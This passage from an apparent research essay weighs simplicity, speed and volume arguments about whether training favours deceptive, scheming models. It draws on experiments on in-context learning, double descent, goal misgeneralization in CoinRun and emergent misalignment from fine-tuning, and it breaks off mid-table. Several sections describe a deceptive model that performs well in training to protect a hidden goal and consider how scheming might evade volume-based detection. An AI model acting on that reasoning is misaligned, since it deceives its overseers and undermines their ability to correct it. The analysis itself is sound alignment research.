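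The researchers trained a new network from random weights for each dataset size, so they varied the amount of data rather than the training path. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the watermark experiments, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones. The networks needed less data to switch to shape when colour was less reliable, and more data to switch to watermarks when the bank of patterns was larger. Across all the setups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually, probably because a network can use two clues at once.

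However, Marty and colleagues measured L by training networks on data in which only one clue was informative and adding up the extra loss before the networks had learned it, not by the length of a program. A "simple" clue is thus one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each clue separately predicts which one they will use when several are available. This is useful for forecasting, but it's weaker evidence that training favours short programs.

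More data moved the networks from colour to shape only because colour sometimes gave the wrong answer. In Ajeya Cotra's example of red and blue shapes, colour and shape always agree, so no amount of similar data would make the network switch. The watermark result suggests that if some quirk of the training environment predicts reward slightly better than the goal developers intended, more data should eventually favour a model that exploits the quirk.

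### In-context learning that appears and fades

Some networks change how they solve a task long after they have learned to solve it. In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that this ability can disappear if training continues.

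Researchers showed a 12-layer transformer eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Three of the eight were of the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters and ignore the eight examples. To find out which it was doing, they replaced the labels in the prompt with 0 and 1 at random, so that only copying would work.

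An earlier study stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the ability to copy reached its peak. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the copying test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Two runs started from different random weights gave similar results. The 32,000 labelled images stayed the same and only their combinations changed, so the experiment is close to a test of more steps on the same data.

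A penalty on the sum of squared weights removed the fading over the period tested, which suggests that copying needs a smaller weight norm than memorising. The fading came back when the penalty was stronger.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later identified the strategy that replaced in-context learning in two-layer transformers. The network had learned which label belonged to each character, but it could answer only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The second layer copied labels in both strategies. The strategy changed because the first layer stopped passing on information about the preceding image.

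The researchers suggested that copying did not last because it was slightly less accurate at matching different drawings of the same character. When they put the exact image from the question into the prompt, copying persisted, including in 12-layer networks. This is good evidence that a small difference in loss caused the reversal, because they had used a simple mathematical model to choose the change before running the test.

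*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measured loss and complexity during a similar reversal. Each sequence contained 16 noisy input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule from a fixed list of M rules. A two-layer transformer could estimate the rule from the pairs alone, which works for any linear rule, or compare the pairs with a memorised list, which gives a lower training loss. Training lasted 150,000 steps without weight decay and used 1,024 new sequences at each step, so the number of steps and the amount of data grew together.

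With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached the general method and then moved to the memorised list. They performed best on new rules at about step 2,600 with 16 rules and step 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more rules, they ended up close to the general method.

The free-energy formula offers an explanation. As the list gets longer, memorising it reduces the loss by less and requires a more complex network, so the general method should last longer in training. Carroll and colleagues calculated the loss of both methods and found that the gap shrank as the list grew. They also estimated the learning coefficients of the trained networks. The memorising networks' coefficient rose above the general method's at about the list length where the reversal first appeared, but it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules.

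The theory also implies that the general method should always be replaced eventually, but with long lists it wasn't. Carroll and colleagues considered insufficient training, limited capacity, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as explanations, but could not settle on one.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the timing. They write the log-odds of memorising over the general method after N training steps as

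γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

where ΔL is how much loss memorising saves, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of memorising and of the general method. They estimated these complexities by compressing the code and data that each method needs. They then fitted α, β and γ to the predictions of some of their trained networks. The formula matched the networks closely, including under conditions they had not used for the fit. It also implied that the time before the reversal should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. They observed this, though the last two reversals came later than predicted.

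If α is ½, for example, halving the loss saved by memorising makes the reversal take four times as long. The exponent β, which sets how much complexity counts, is fitted to the networks, so the formula predicts the pattern of the reversal but not the strength of the simplicity bias.

### Which argument would have predicted the fading?

A simplicity argument based only on description length would have predicted that copying from the prompt wins at first, because it has a shorter description than a table of 1,600 characters. But it would also have predicted that copying stays. The reversal makes sense only if a small saving in loss can eventually outweigh a longer description. With that addition, a supporter could have predicted the result of Carroll and colleagues, because the losses of the two methods can be calculated in advance. The result with handwritten characters was harder to predict,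 because both strategies can answer every training question correctly and a supporter would have had to know beforehand that copying had a slightly higher loss.

The volume argument leads to much the same prediction for more data, with the learning coefficient in place of K. For more steps on the same images, a supporter would have to claim that memorising always had the larger volume and that copying was quicker to find. This is possible, but nobody has measured those volumes. Copying's smaller weight norm is a reason to doubt it, since Zhang and colleagues argued that small norms and large volumes often go together.

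The speed argument would have correctly predicted the final strategy, though probably by luck. Copying needs two serial steps, attaching each image to its label and then finding the match, while a one-layer network can learn the strategy that replaced copying. But training did not penalise running time, and the two-layer networks kept using both layers. When the researchers blocked either of two kinds of information that the first layer passed to the second, accuracy fell from 98.7% to below 60% (guessing gives 50%).

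None of the three explains why copying appeared so quickly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that its appearance depended on the networks' earlier training. They first trained networks on data that only the later strategy could solve, then switched to the usual data. Copying appeared briefly if they switched early and never appeared if they switched late. Both groups ended with the same strategy, so here the earlier training affected only what the networks did along the way.

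In grokking, a network moves in the opposite direction, from memorising to a general rule. Carroll and colleagues note that the formula's two main terms cannot explain a change that lowers complexity while the loss stays the same.

### Would a deceptive goal survive more training?

Hubinger argues that a deceptive goal "crystallizes" once it has formed, because the loss no longer depends on what the goal is. After that, only regularisation could change it.

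The network with two weights from the first section shows how slowly that might happen. The loss fixes the sum of its weights for colour and shape, but not their difference. Without weight decay, a network that starts at (1, 0) keeps sorting by colour however long it trains. With decay, the difference shrinks as any weight does when it gets no gradient from the data. At the settings Varma and colleagues used, most of the difference would be gone after 1,000 steps. With a tenth of their learning rate and a tenth of their weight decay, this would take 100,000 steps.

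If a deceptive goal behaves like this difference, weight decay should gradually replace it with the long-term goal that needs the smallest weights. The model would stay deceptive throughout, because without some long-term goal it would have no reason to comply. Hubinger's account of high path dependence would then describe the goal early in training, and a bias towards small weights would describe it after a very long run.

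This stability depends on an exact tie in performance. Copying from the prompt also solved its training task, but a solution with slightly lower loss displaced it over millions of steps. If strategic reasoning even slightly reduces a deceptive model's performance, further training could favour a model that doesn't need that reasoning. Further training could also favour the deceptive model if the alternative is a corrigible model that performs worse because its pointer is slightly wrong.

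Hubinger's argument also assumes that training can improve the rest of the model without changing the goal. In the two-layer transformers, both strategies used the same second layer, and changing the first layer was enough to switch between them. If a large model's goal shares weights with its other abilities, training on those abilities could change the goal even though the goal doesn't affect the loss.

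*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies something closer to a goal than the work on handwritten characters does. An agent learned to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of the sampled episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, fell in sudden stages, and the estimated learning coefficient rose at the same times. Each change brought the agent more reward, whereas a deceptive model that already performs perfectly would gain no reward from changing its goal.

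## What do more parameters favour?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that larger models can run slower algorithms with shorter descriptions, so increasing model size moves selection away from speed and towards simplicity. If he is right, increasing model size weakens the selection for speed, which is the main pressure against deceptive models.

A network can gain parameters by adding layers or by widening existing ones, but only adding layers lets it take more serial steps. Hubinger's evidence comes from wider networks.

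### The double descent curve

A language model's width is the size of its internal representation. In one experiment on a translation task, as models got wider, their test loss (the loss on examples outside the training data) first fell, then rose to a peak and fell again. This pattern is called double descent. The peak came at about the width where a model first fits its training data almost perfectly.

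Hubinger reasons that a speed prior would pick the smallest model that fits the data, and that model has the worst test loss on his graph. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior and that pressure for speed therefore makes models generalise badly.

The peak also appears in linear regression, where the model is just a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose there are n training examples with noisy labels, the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and training picks the smallest weights whenever several settings fit exactly. With d weights, the noise adds this much to the average squared error on new examples:

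σ² · d/(n − d − 1) if d < n − 1, and σ² · n/(d − n − 1) if d > n + 1

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² at 50 weights, 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98. It is back down to 11σ² at 110 weights, σ² at 200 and 0.1σ² at 1,000. When d is close to n, there is hardly any choice of weights that fit, and they must take extreme values to reproduce the noise. With many more weights, training can choose a setting that spreads the noise thinly.

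Every model in this example has a single layer, so serial steps don't contribute to the peak. The translation curve doesn't vary depth either, only the total number of operations, so it provides little evidence about the extra reasoning steps that a deceptive model needs.

The curve doesn't clearly separate speed from simplicity either. The smallest model that fits the data needs the fewest operations, but it also has the fewest parameters to write down, so someone who measured simplicity by parameter count could read the same curve as evidence against simplicity.

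*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) discusses a learning rule of this kind, which always picks the smallest network that fits. By a standard theorem, if that network has S bits and there are N examples, its error is very likely to be below about 0.69 S/N, so the rule generalises well when N is large compared with S. This is compatible with the peak, because a network that can memorise any N yes-or-no labels must have at least N bits, and at that size the theorem guarantees only an error below about 69%, which is worse than guessing.

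The curve also depends on which solutions gradient descent finds. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained image classifiers of several widths on at most 32 examples, and the narrowest ones generalised worst. When they trained the narrowest network on 400 examples, it still fitted them all and generalised much better. So the narrow network has weights that generalise well, but SGD doesn't find them from a few examples. The worst point on Hubinger's curve may likewise reflect the optimiser, and a faster or better solution of the same size might exist.

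### Would the peak vanish in simplicity order?

Hubinger regards double descent as evidence about inductive biases rather than as the problem. He thinks the peak in test error arises because the order in which models become available as a network grows favours simplicity less strongly than SGD does when it selects among the available models. For example, suppose a table of memorised answers fits into a network of width 40, but a short general rule needs width 60. A network of width 40 can then only memorise, while one of width 60 can do either, and SGD picks the rule.

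If we could instead try models in order of increasing description length, we would reach the rule before the table. Hubinger predicts that double descent would then disappear, because the first model to fit the data well would also generalise best. This is plausible even when a few labels are wrong, since the shortest program that fits the data may be the true rule plus a list of exceptions.

A test would need a way to rank models by simplicity. Parameter count won't work, because the translation curve already runs from few parameters to many and still has a peak. For small functions, the Lempel-Ziv measure could replace K. The experiments that compare random networks with trained ones don't test the forecast, because they select networks by volume or gradient descent, not by simplicity.

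A successful test would show that simple models do better on new examples of the task, but not which goal a large model learns. Hubinger's three classes of model all perform equally well, so a gain in ordinary test accuracy doesn't favour any of them.

### Why wide networks leave room for narrow functions

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that if a narrow network can compute a function, a wide network with random weights computes it surprisingly often. The volume argument for larger networks therefore doesn't depend on a search for that function.

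Take a network with d₀ inputs, one hidden layer of d neurons and one output. Each weight takes one of Q values with equal probability, and zero is one of the values. Suppose a narrow network with only d* hidden neurons computes the target function. The wide network computes the same function if d* of its neurons copy the narrow network's weights and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then be anything, because nothing they compute reaches the output. This fixes d₀d* + d weights, so the volume of the function is at least

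Q^−(d₀d* + d).

With 100 inputs, 10 neurons in the narrow network, 1,000 in the wide one and 16 possible values per weight, the wide network has 101,000 weights, but only 2,000 of them have to take particular values for it to compute the narrow network's function. That function's volume is therefore at least 2^−8,000, while any single setting of all the weights has a volume of 2^−404,000.

Given this volume, Buzaglo and colleagues' bound implies that about 56,000 examples are enough for a random network that fits them all to have an error below 10%, with 95% confidence. Using a count of all the weights instead of the volume would raise this to about 2.8 million examples.

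In a network with more layers, an idle neuron needs a zero weight to every working neuron in the next layer, and the number of fixed weights grows faster with width. If each neuron also has its own scaling factor, as in some common designs, fixing that factor at zero is enough to switch the neuron off. The number of fixed parameters then grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

The upper bound from Valle Pérez and colleagues limits the volume of complex functions, whereas this theorem sets a minimum volume for functions that a narrow network of the same depth can compute. Those functions are a narrower class than functions with short programs. The theorem also relies on idle neurons being harmless, but in Musat's looped networks, random draws almost never produce any output as the network grows.

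Nobody knows how narrow a network could be and still solve realistic tasks. ResNet50, an image classifier, makes errors on about 25% of a large set of photographs called ImageNet. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that applying the theorem to it would require a network with a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters to compute the correct labels. They could not check whether such a network exists, because training one that small might fail even if the right weights existed.

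Widening a network has little effect on which narrow functions have the most volume. In the example, a function that needs 20 neurons has a minimum volume 4,000 bits smaller than one that needs 10, whatever the width of the large network. That figure leaves out the choice of positions for the copied neurons, which slightly favours the 20-neuron function as width grows. Doubling the width roughly doubles the choices for each copied neuron, adding about 20 bits to the 20-neuron function's volume and about 10 bits to the other's. The net gain of about 10 bits is tiny compared with 4,000, but it could matter when two solutions are almost tied. These comparisons use only the minimum volumes, so the true ratios could differ.

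### Random networks against trained ones

If volume decides what training finds, random networks that happen to fit the training data should generalise about as well as trained ones. Chiang and colleagues (2022) tested this with the guess and check procedure. Peleg and Hein report that Chiang's team compared random and trained networks with similar loss, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights, and found that they generalised about equally well. Chiang's team concluded that good generalisation comes mainly from the network's design and that SGD's own bias is secondary.

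Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for these networks. Large weights give confident outputs, so once the network gets every training example right, the loss and its gradient are too small for SGD to improve the network much further.

In one experiment, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks that correctly sorted 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With large initial weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, against 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did no better than it had with large ones, as one would expect of ReLU networks. When Peleg and Hein used SGD to train random networks that already fitted the data, almost all of them improved.

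Peleg and Hein also disputed the claim that width helps random networks. Chiang and colleagues had divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms, which doesn't allow a fair comparison between networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by how sharply the output responds to the input, wider random networks did worse at a fixed loss. Because the result depended so much on the choice of divisor, they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy.

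On that measure, wider networks trained with SGD generalised better, while random networks of different widths did about equally well and were equally likely to fit the data. Deeper random networks fitted the data less often and generalised worse, and deeper networks trained with SGD did worse or about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the design of the network. They still expect depth to help when there is enough data.

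The width result is evidence against a simple volume argument, which predicted no improvement with width, whereas trained networks did improve. But the evidence comes from tasks with two classes and at most 32 examples, because guess and check takes too much compute beyond that. Random guessing would get all 32 yes-or-no labels right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues avoided that limit in networks of up to a million parameters by measuring volumes with the method that Zhang and colleagues later applied to grokking (*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, 2025). The published version (2026) reports that networks from the largest regions generally did better than those trained with SGD.

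This advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough. Yang's group disagrees with Peleg and Hein about whether random or trained networks generalise better, but in both sets of experiments extra width helped SGD more than it helped random sampling. A developer relying on volume alone would therefore predict a wide trained network's behaviour less well than a narrow one's, at least on tasks like these.

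Findings about depth also conflict. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured volumes in a small fully connected network that learned to separate points on spirals. The networks in the largest regions had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. Spirals are hard to separate with few layers, so depth may help on this task in a way that it doesn't on 16 pictures of digits.

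### From 30 images to 600

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because Peleg and Hein had used very little training data and Yang's group much more. Pakman's group chose an intermediate range of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten classes. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes.

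The base network had one convolutional layer, which scans the image for small patterns, then a layer of 64 neurons and an output layer. It had 75,958 weights. A deeper version added a second convolutional layer and had 76,282 weights. A wider version had 128 neurons instead of 64 and 151,862 weights. With only two possible values per weight, the base network has about 10^22,866 possible settings.

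No one can count that many networks directly, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of how many settings give training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Each step flips a few weights, between three and nine, and measures the new accuracies A′ and Q′. The walk moves to the new setting with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

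and otherwise stays where it is. The algorithm then multiplies the estimate for its current combination by a factor f, which makes that combination less attractive in future. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues. By the time f is almost exactly 1, the estimates are close to proportional to the true counts.

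Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once on overlapping ranges of test accuracy and let them exchange settings. The longest run took 645 hours. Among the settings that got every training image right, they found the most common test accuracy. The number of settings drops so steeply on either side that a random network that fits the data will almost certainly have about this accuracy. They compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set (GD) and on small batches (SGD), both adapted to binary weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

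| Images | Network | MNIST: random | GD | SGD | Fashion: random | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
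| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Averaged over the six combinations of network and dataset, GD's lead over random networks fell from 27 percentage points with 30 images to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. SGD's lead fell from 23 to 10 and then to about 8. The lead shrank in all twelve comparisons between 30 and 300 images, but between 300 and 600 it grew in four, three of which involved the deeper network.

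Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile the earlier studies, but the support for it in the table is weaker than it looks in percentage points. On MNIST, random base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained with GD when there were 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random networks did not catch up with trained ones in any of the 18 settings, so the claim that they eventually do rests on Yang's experiments with larger datasets.

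Doubling the width raised the accuracy of random networks with one tiny exception, by 1.5 points on average, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect. Depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the choice of networks and datasets. Width also increased gradient descent's lead over random networks in eight of the twelve comparisons, which fits other evidence that trained networks gain more from width than random ones do. But binary weights are unusual, and gradient descent needs a special method to train them, so neither result necessarily carries over to ordinary networks.

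### The volume around a trained network

These sampling methods are far too slow for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the volume around one trained network. They start from its weights, choose a random direction and search for the distance at which the network's outputs differ from the original's by more than a small cutoff. To estimate the volume, they raise that distance to the power of the number of parameters and average the result over random directions.

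With millions of parameters, a few unusually long directions account for nearly all of the average. Random sampling almost never finds them, so a naive estimate is likely to be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already keeps during training.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initial weights would land in the region around the trained network with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. In the worked example with invented numbers, the corrigible model and the deceptive class differ in volume by only 5 bits. Detecting such a difference in a model like Pythia would require estimates accurate to about four parts in a billion, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close theirs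 are to the truth. The region around one trained network also leaves out other weight settings that compute the same function, such as those that result from swapping two hidden neurons.

The method can detect large differences between networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one normally and one "poisoned" with an extra penalty that made it do badly on a held-out set of images. Both did well and behaved alike on their training images, but the poisoned network ended up with the smaller local volume, even when they measured volume only on those images. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000, when it began to overfit.

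This loosely supports the volume argument, since the network that generalised better had more volume. Scherlis and Belrose don't believe that training picks weight settings strictly in proportion to volume, but they find it more reasonable that it chooses between separate low-loss regions that way. They also suggest that optimisers such as Adam weaken the bias towards simple functions by partly undoing the uneven mapping from weights to functions. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or its variants, so volume may be a poorer guide to those models than to small networks trained with plain SGD.

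### What growth would do to the choice of goal

Under the simplicity argument, adding parameters helps the deceptive model only until the network is large enough to fit it. Further growth even reduces that model's advantage if a short goal helps only by freeing parameters. If Carlsmith is right that a scheming model needs about ten of its 10,000 serial steps to decide to play along, large models probably have room for this already, and the shift from speed to simplicity that Hubinger describes may be mostly over.

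Under the speed argument, a penalty on serial steps stays the same when developers only widen the network. But the scheming model's extra operations would become a smaller share of the total, so any disadvantage that depends on that share should shrink. Growth would then help schemers for a reason unrelated to description length.

Under the volume argument, the effect of adding parameters depends on what those parameters do. In the worked example, the corrigible model has 32 times the volume of the deceptive class. If a deceptive model needed five more neurons than the corrigible one, doubling the width would multiply its volume by about 32 relative to the corrigible model's, making the two about equal. If it needed fewer neurons than the corrigible one, widening the network would increase the corrigible model's lead.

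A larger network may also represent more concepts. Suppose a goal is a pointer to one of M concepts, random weights are equally likely to give any pointer, and a fixed share of the concepts would make suitable goals for a schemer. As M grows, the total volume of schemers then stays the same, while the volume of the pointer to the intended concept falls as 1/M. Doubling the number of concepts would therefore double the odds in favour of scheming. This is the counting argument in terms of volume, and it depends on the unsupported assumption that all pointers are equally likely.

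None of the experiments on width or volume can check these predictions, because their networks classified images, separated points or predicted text, and the researchers compared their accuracy or volume, not their goals. The poisoned classifier comes closest, since it behaved like the normal one on the training images and differently elsewhere. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates might eventually help detect scheming, but they could recognise the poisoned network because its bad behaviour took extra information to specify. If Hubinger is right that a schemer has a shorter description than an honest model, the schemer might have the larger local volume, and a detector that looked for small volumes would flag the honest model.

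## Do experiments on models' goals separate the arguments?

Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about what happens when developers train a model on a more complicated objective. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that internally and corrigibly aligned models then need longer descriptions, while the length of the deceptive model's description is "essentially fixed", so training should eventually favor deception. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would shorten a model's description very little, which suggests that the objective's complexity hardly matters. Experiments on small agents and fine-tuned language models concern goals, or something close to them, but they bear on this dispute only indirectly.

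### A more complicated objective

In the worked example with invented numbers, the corrigible model has 240 bits and the deceptive model has 200. If a more complicated objective lengthens the corrigible model's pointer, each extra bit doubles the odds in favour of deception under the simplicity prior. Twenty extra bits raise the odds from about a trillion to one to about a million trillion to one.

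A penalty of c bits per step can offset this, but it has to grow as the objective gets more complicated. The two models tie at c = (40 + b)/8, which is 5 for the original objective and 10 when b is 40. A penalty just strong enough to rule out deception on a simple task would therefore be too weak on a more complicated one.

This assumes that the deceptive model still needs only eight extra steps, but working out what training rewards probably takes longer when the objective is complicated. If every ten extra bits cost it one more step, the deceptive model wins only when

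40 + b > c(8 + b/10).

At c = 6 the deceptive model wins once b exceeds 20, but at c = 10 or more it never wins, however complicated the objective. So Hubinger's claim that it "eventually" wins depends on how fast its running time grows, and he mentions only a couple of extra steps.

The volume argument could start to favor the deceptive class long before that class has a large simplicity advantage. The corrigible model starts with 32 times the volume of the deceptive class, so if each extra bit in its description halves its volume, the two volumes are equal after five extra bits. But description length only sets an upper limit on volume, and the real volume might fall faster or slower.

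Hubinger guesses that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, won't produce deceptive models, mainly because prediction is such a simple objective. An objective like "maximise human approval" worries him more because it may be quite complex. He makes this point about path-dependent training, where a complicated goal is hard for SGD to get exactly right, but the argument from description length supports the same conclusion. Carlsmith, though, doesn't see why prediction error would be a much simpler goal than reward.

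### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and it knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would then save at most about a million, or a millionth of the model.

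Even that overstates the schemer's advantage, because every model needs the concept anyway and the schemer saves only the parameters needed to turn it into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the harder concept to learn, but a mind that already has both concepts may need no more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

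His limit of 50 bits for a pointer therefore caps b. A more complicated objective lengthens the world model for all three classes, while the pointer stays short. If a short goal also helps only by freeing parameters, as Carlsmith assumes, the odds of deception should barely change as the objective gets more complicated.

Carlsmith also doubts that the usual explanation for a simplicity bias carries over to goals. Real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that favours simple patterns predicts better. But there is no true goal for a model to predict (unless some form of moral realism is right), so favouring simple goals brings no such benefit. This is a good reason not to infer a bias towards simple goals from models' success at prediction. It is less persuasive against a bias that comes from how random weights map onto functions, because that bias could affect goals whether or not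 it was useful.

Carlsmith also objects that very strong selection for simplicity should produce schemers whose goal is something like hydrogen. A defender could reply that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, so a schemer trained on gold coins would pursue gold. Carlsmith answers that the intended goal and the reward are prominent in training too, so they would also be easier to turn into goals.

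Strong selection also weakens the motive for scheming. If training will keep changing a model's goal into a simpler one, the model can't protect the goal by performing well in training. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the model might think the inductive biases could favour it, and so it should also make sure its loss is low. Carlsmith doubts that a model would think this if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

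### Why the agents went right

In CoinRun, the game in Hubinger's example, the agents that learned to go right could not have schemed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. When the researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that switched randomly between moves to the right.

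All three arguments can explain this after the fact. "Go right" is shorter to state than "find the coin and go to it", and it takes less computation because the network needn't locate the coin. It plausibly also has a larger volume, because the weights that would have detected the coin can take almost any value.

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may use features that are simpler or that the network's inductive biases favour, and it may be denser, meaning that the agent can make progress on it more often. The second reason concerns the path training takes, so path dependence is another possible explanation. Langosco and colleagues did not measure the description length, running time or volume of either goal, so their result can't count as a successful prediction for any of the arguments.

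They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin was moved, and doing it in more levels helped further. By the replication's figures, an agent that always went right would still get the coin in over half of the randomised levels, so with 2% randomised it would miss the coin in fewer than one training level in a hundred. Whatever favoured "go right" was too weak to outweigh that small loss of reward over a long training run. This fits the trade-off between loss and description length.

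Two per cent of the 100,000 levels is 2,000, and an agent could in principle have learned to go right in all but those. A huge number of policies follow some such pattern, so a plain count of policies would favour them, but the agents learned something much closer to seeking the coin. A bias towards short descriptions explains this well, because a list of 2,000 exceptions is long. A volume argument plausibly explains it too. A limit on serial steps wouldn't, because looking up an exception in a table can take few steps. This is only weak evidence against speed as the only bias, because the network may have been unable to memorise so many levels.

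In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere at test time. A small change in position was not enough in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where the agent learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Perhaps it lost little reward by heading for the corner while the cheese was never far away.

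In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. It isn't obvious that "yellow" has a shorter description than "line". The two-weight network in the first section would follow colour if colour were the stronger signal in the input, and signal strength alone may explain the agent's choice too.

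The researchers also had to work out which goal the CoinRun agent had learned, since "go right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same behaviour. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had produced two different proxies in networks that shared most of their early layers, so an argument about "the goal" of the agent would have to specify which part of the agent it was about.

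Choosing among candidate goals already takes a prior. Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's goal from its path τ by the rule

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the prior probability of a goal R and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take that path. In a small grid, they could give every reachable square the same prior probability. They acknowledge that in complex environments it is hard to define a useful prior over goals.

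### General and narrow misalignment

Researchers have measured more in the case of emergent misalignment, in which a chat model fine-tuned (trained a little further) on harmful examples from one domain often becomes misaligned in general. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was first published found it highly unexpected.

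Edward Turner and Anna Soligo looked for the reason in a 2025 research update, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. Their model, fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice, and when they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

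A penalty on changes outside medicine did work. For every non-medical example, the researchers measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original chat model's (the KL divergence) and added this to the loss. Fine-tuning with this penalty produced bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also seemed to have no general misalignment, but it appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general solution, and the penalty had only made its effects too weak to notice.

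Turner and Soligo compared the two solutions in three set-ups. One added a single vector to the model's internal state, and the other two added LoRA adapters (small sets of new weights) of different sizes.

| Test | General solution compared with the narrow one | Argument it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss at different weight norms | Lower loss, with a smaller norm | Simplicity, or speed if a small norm means few operations |
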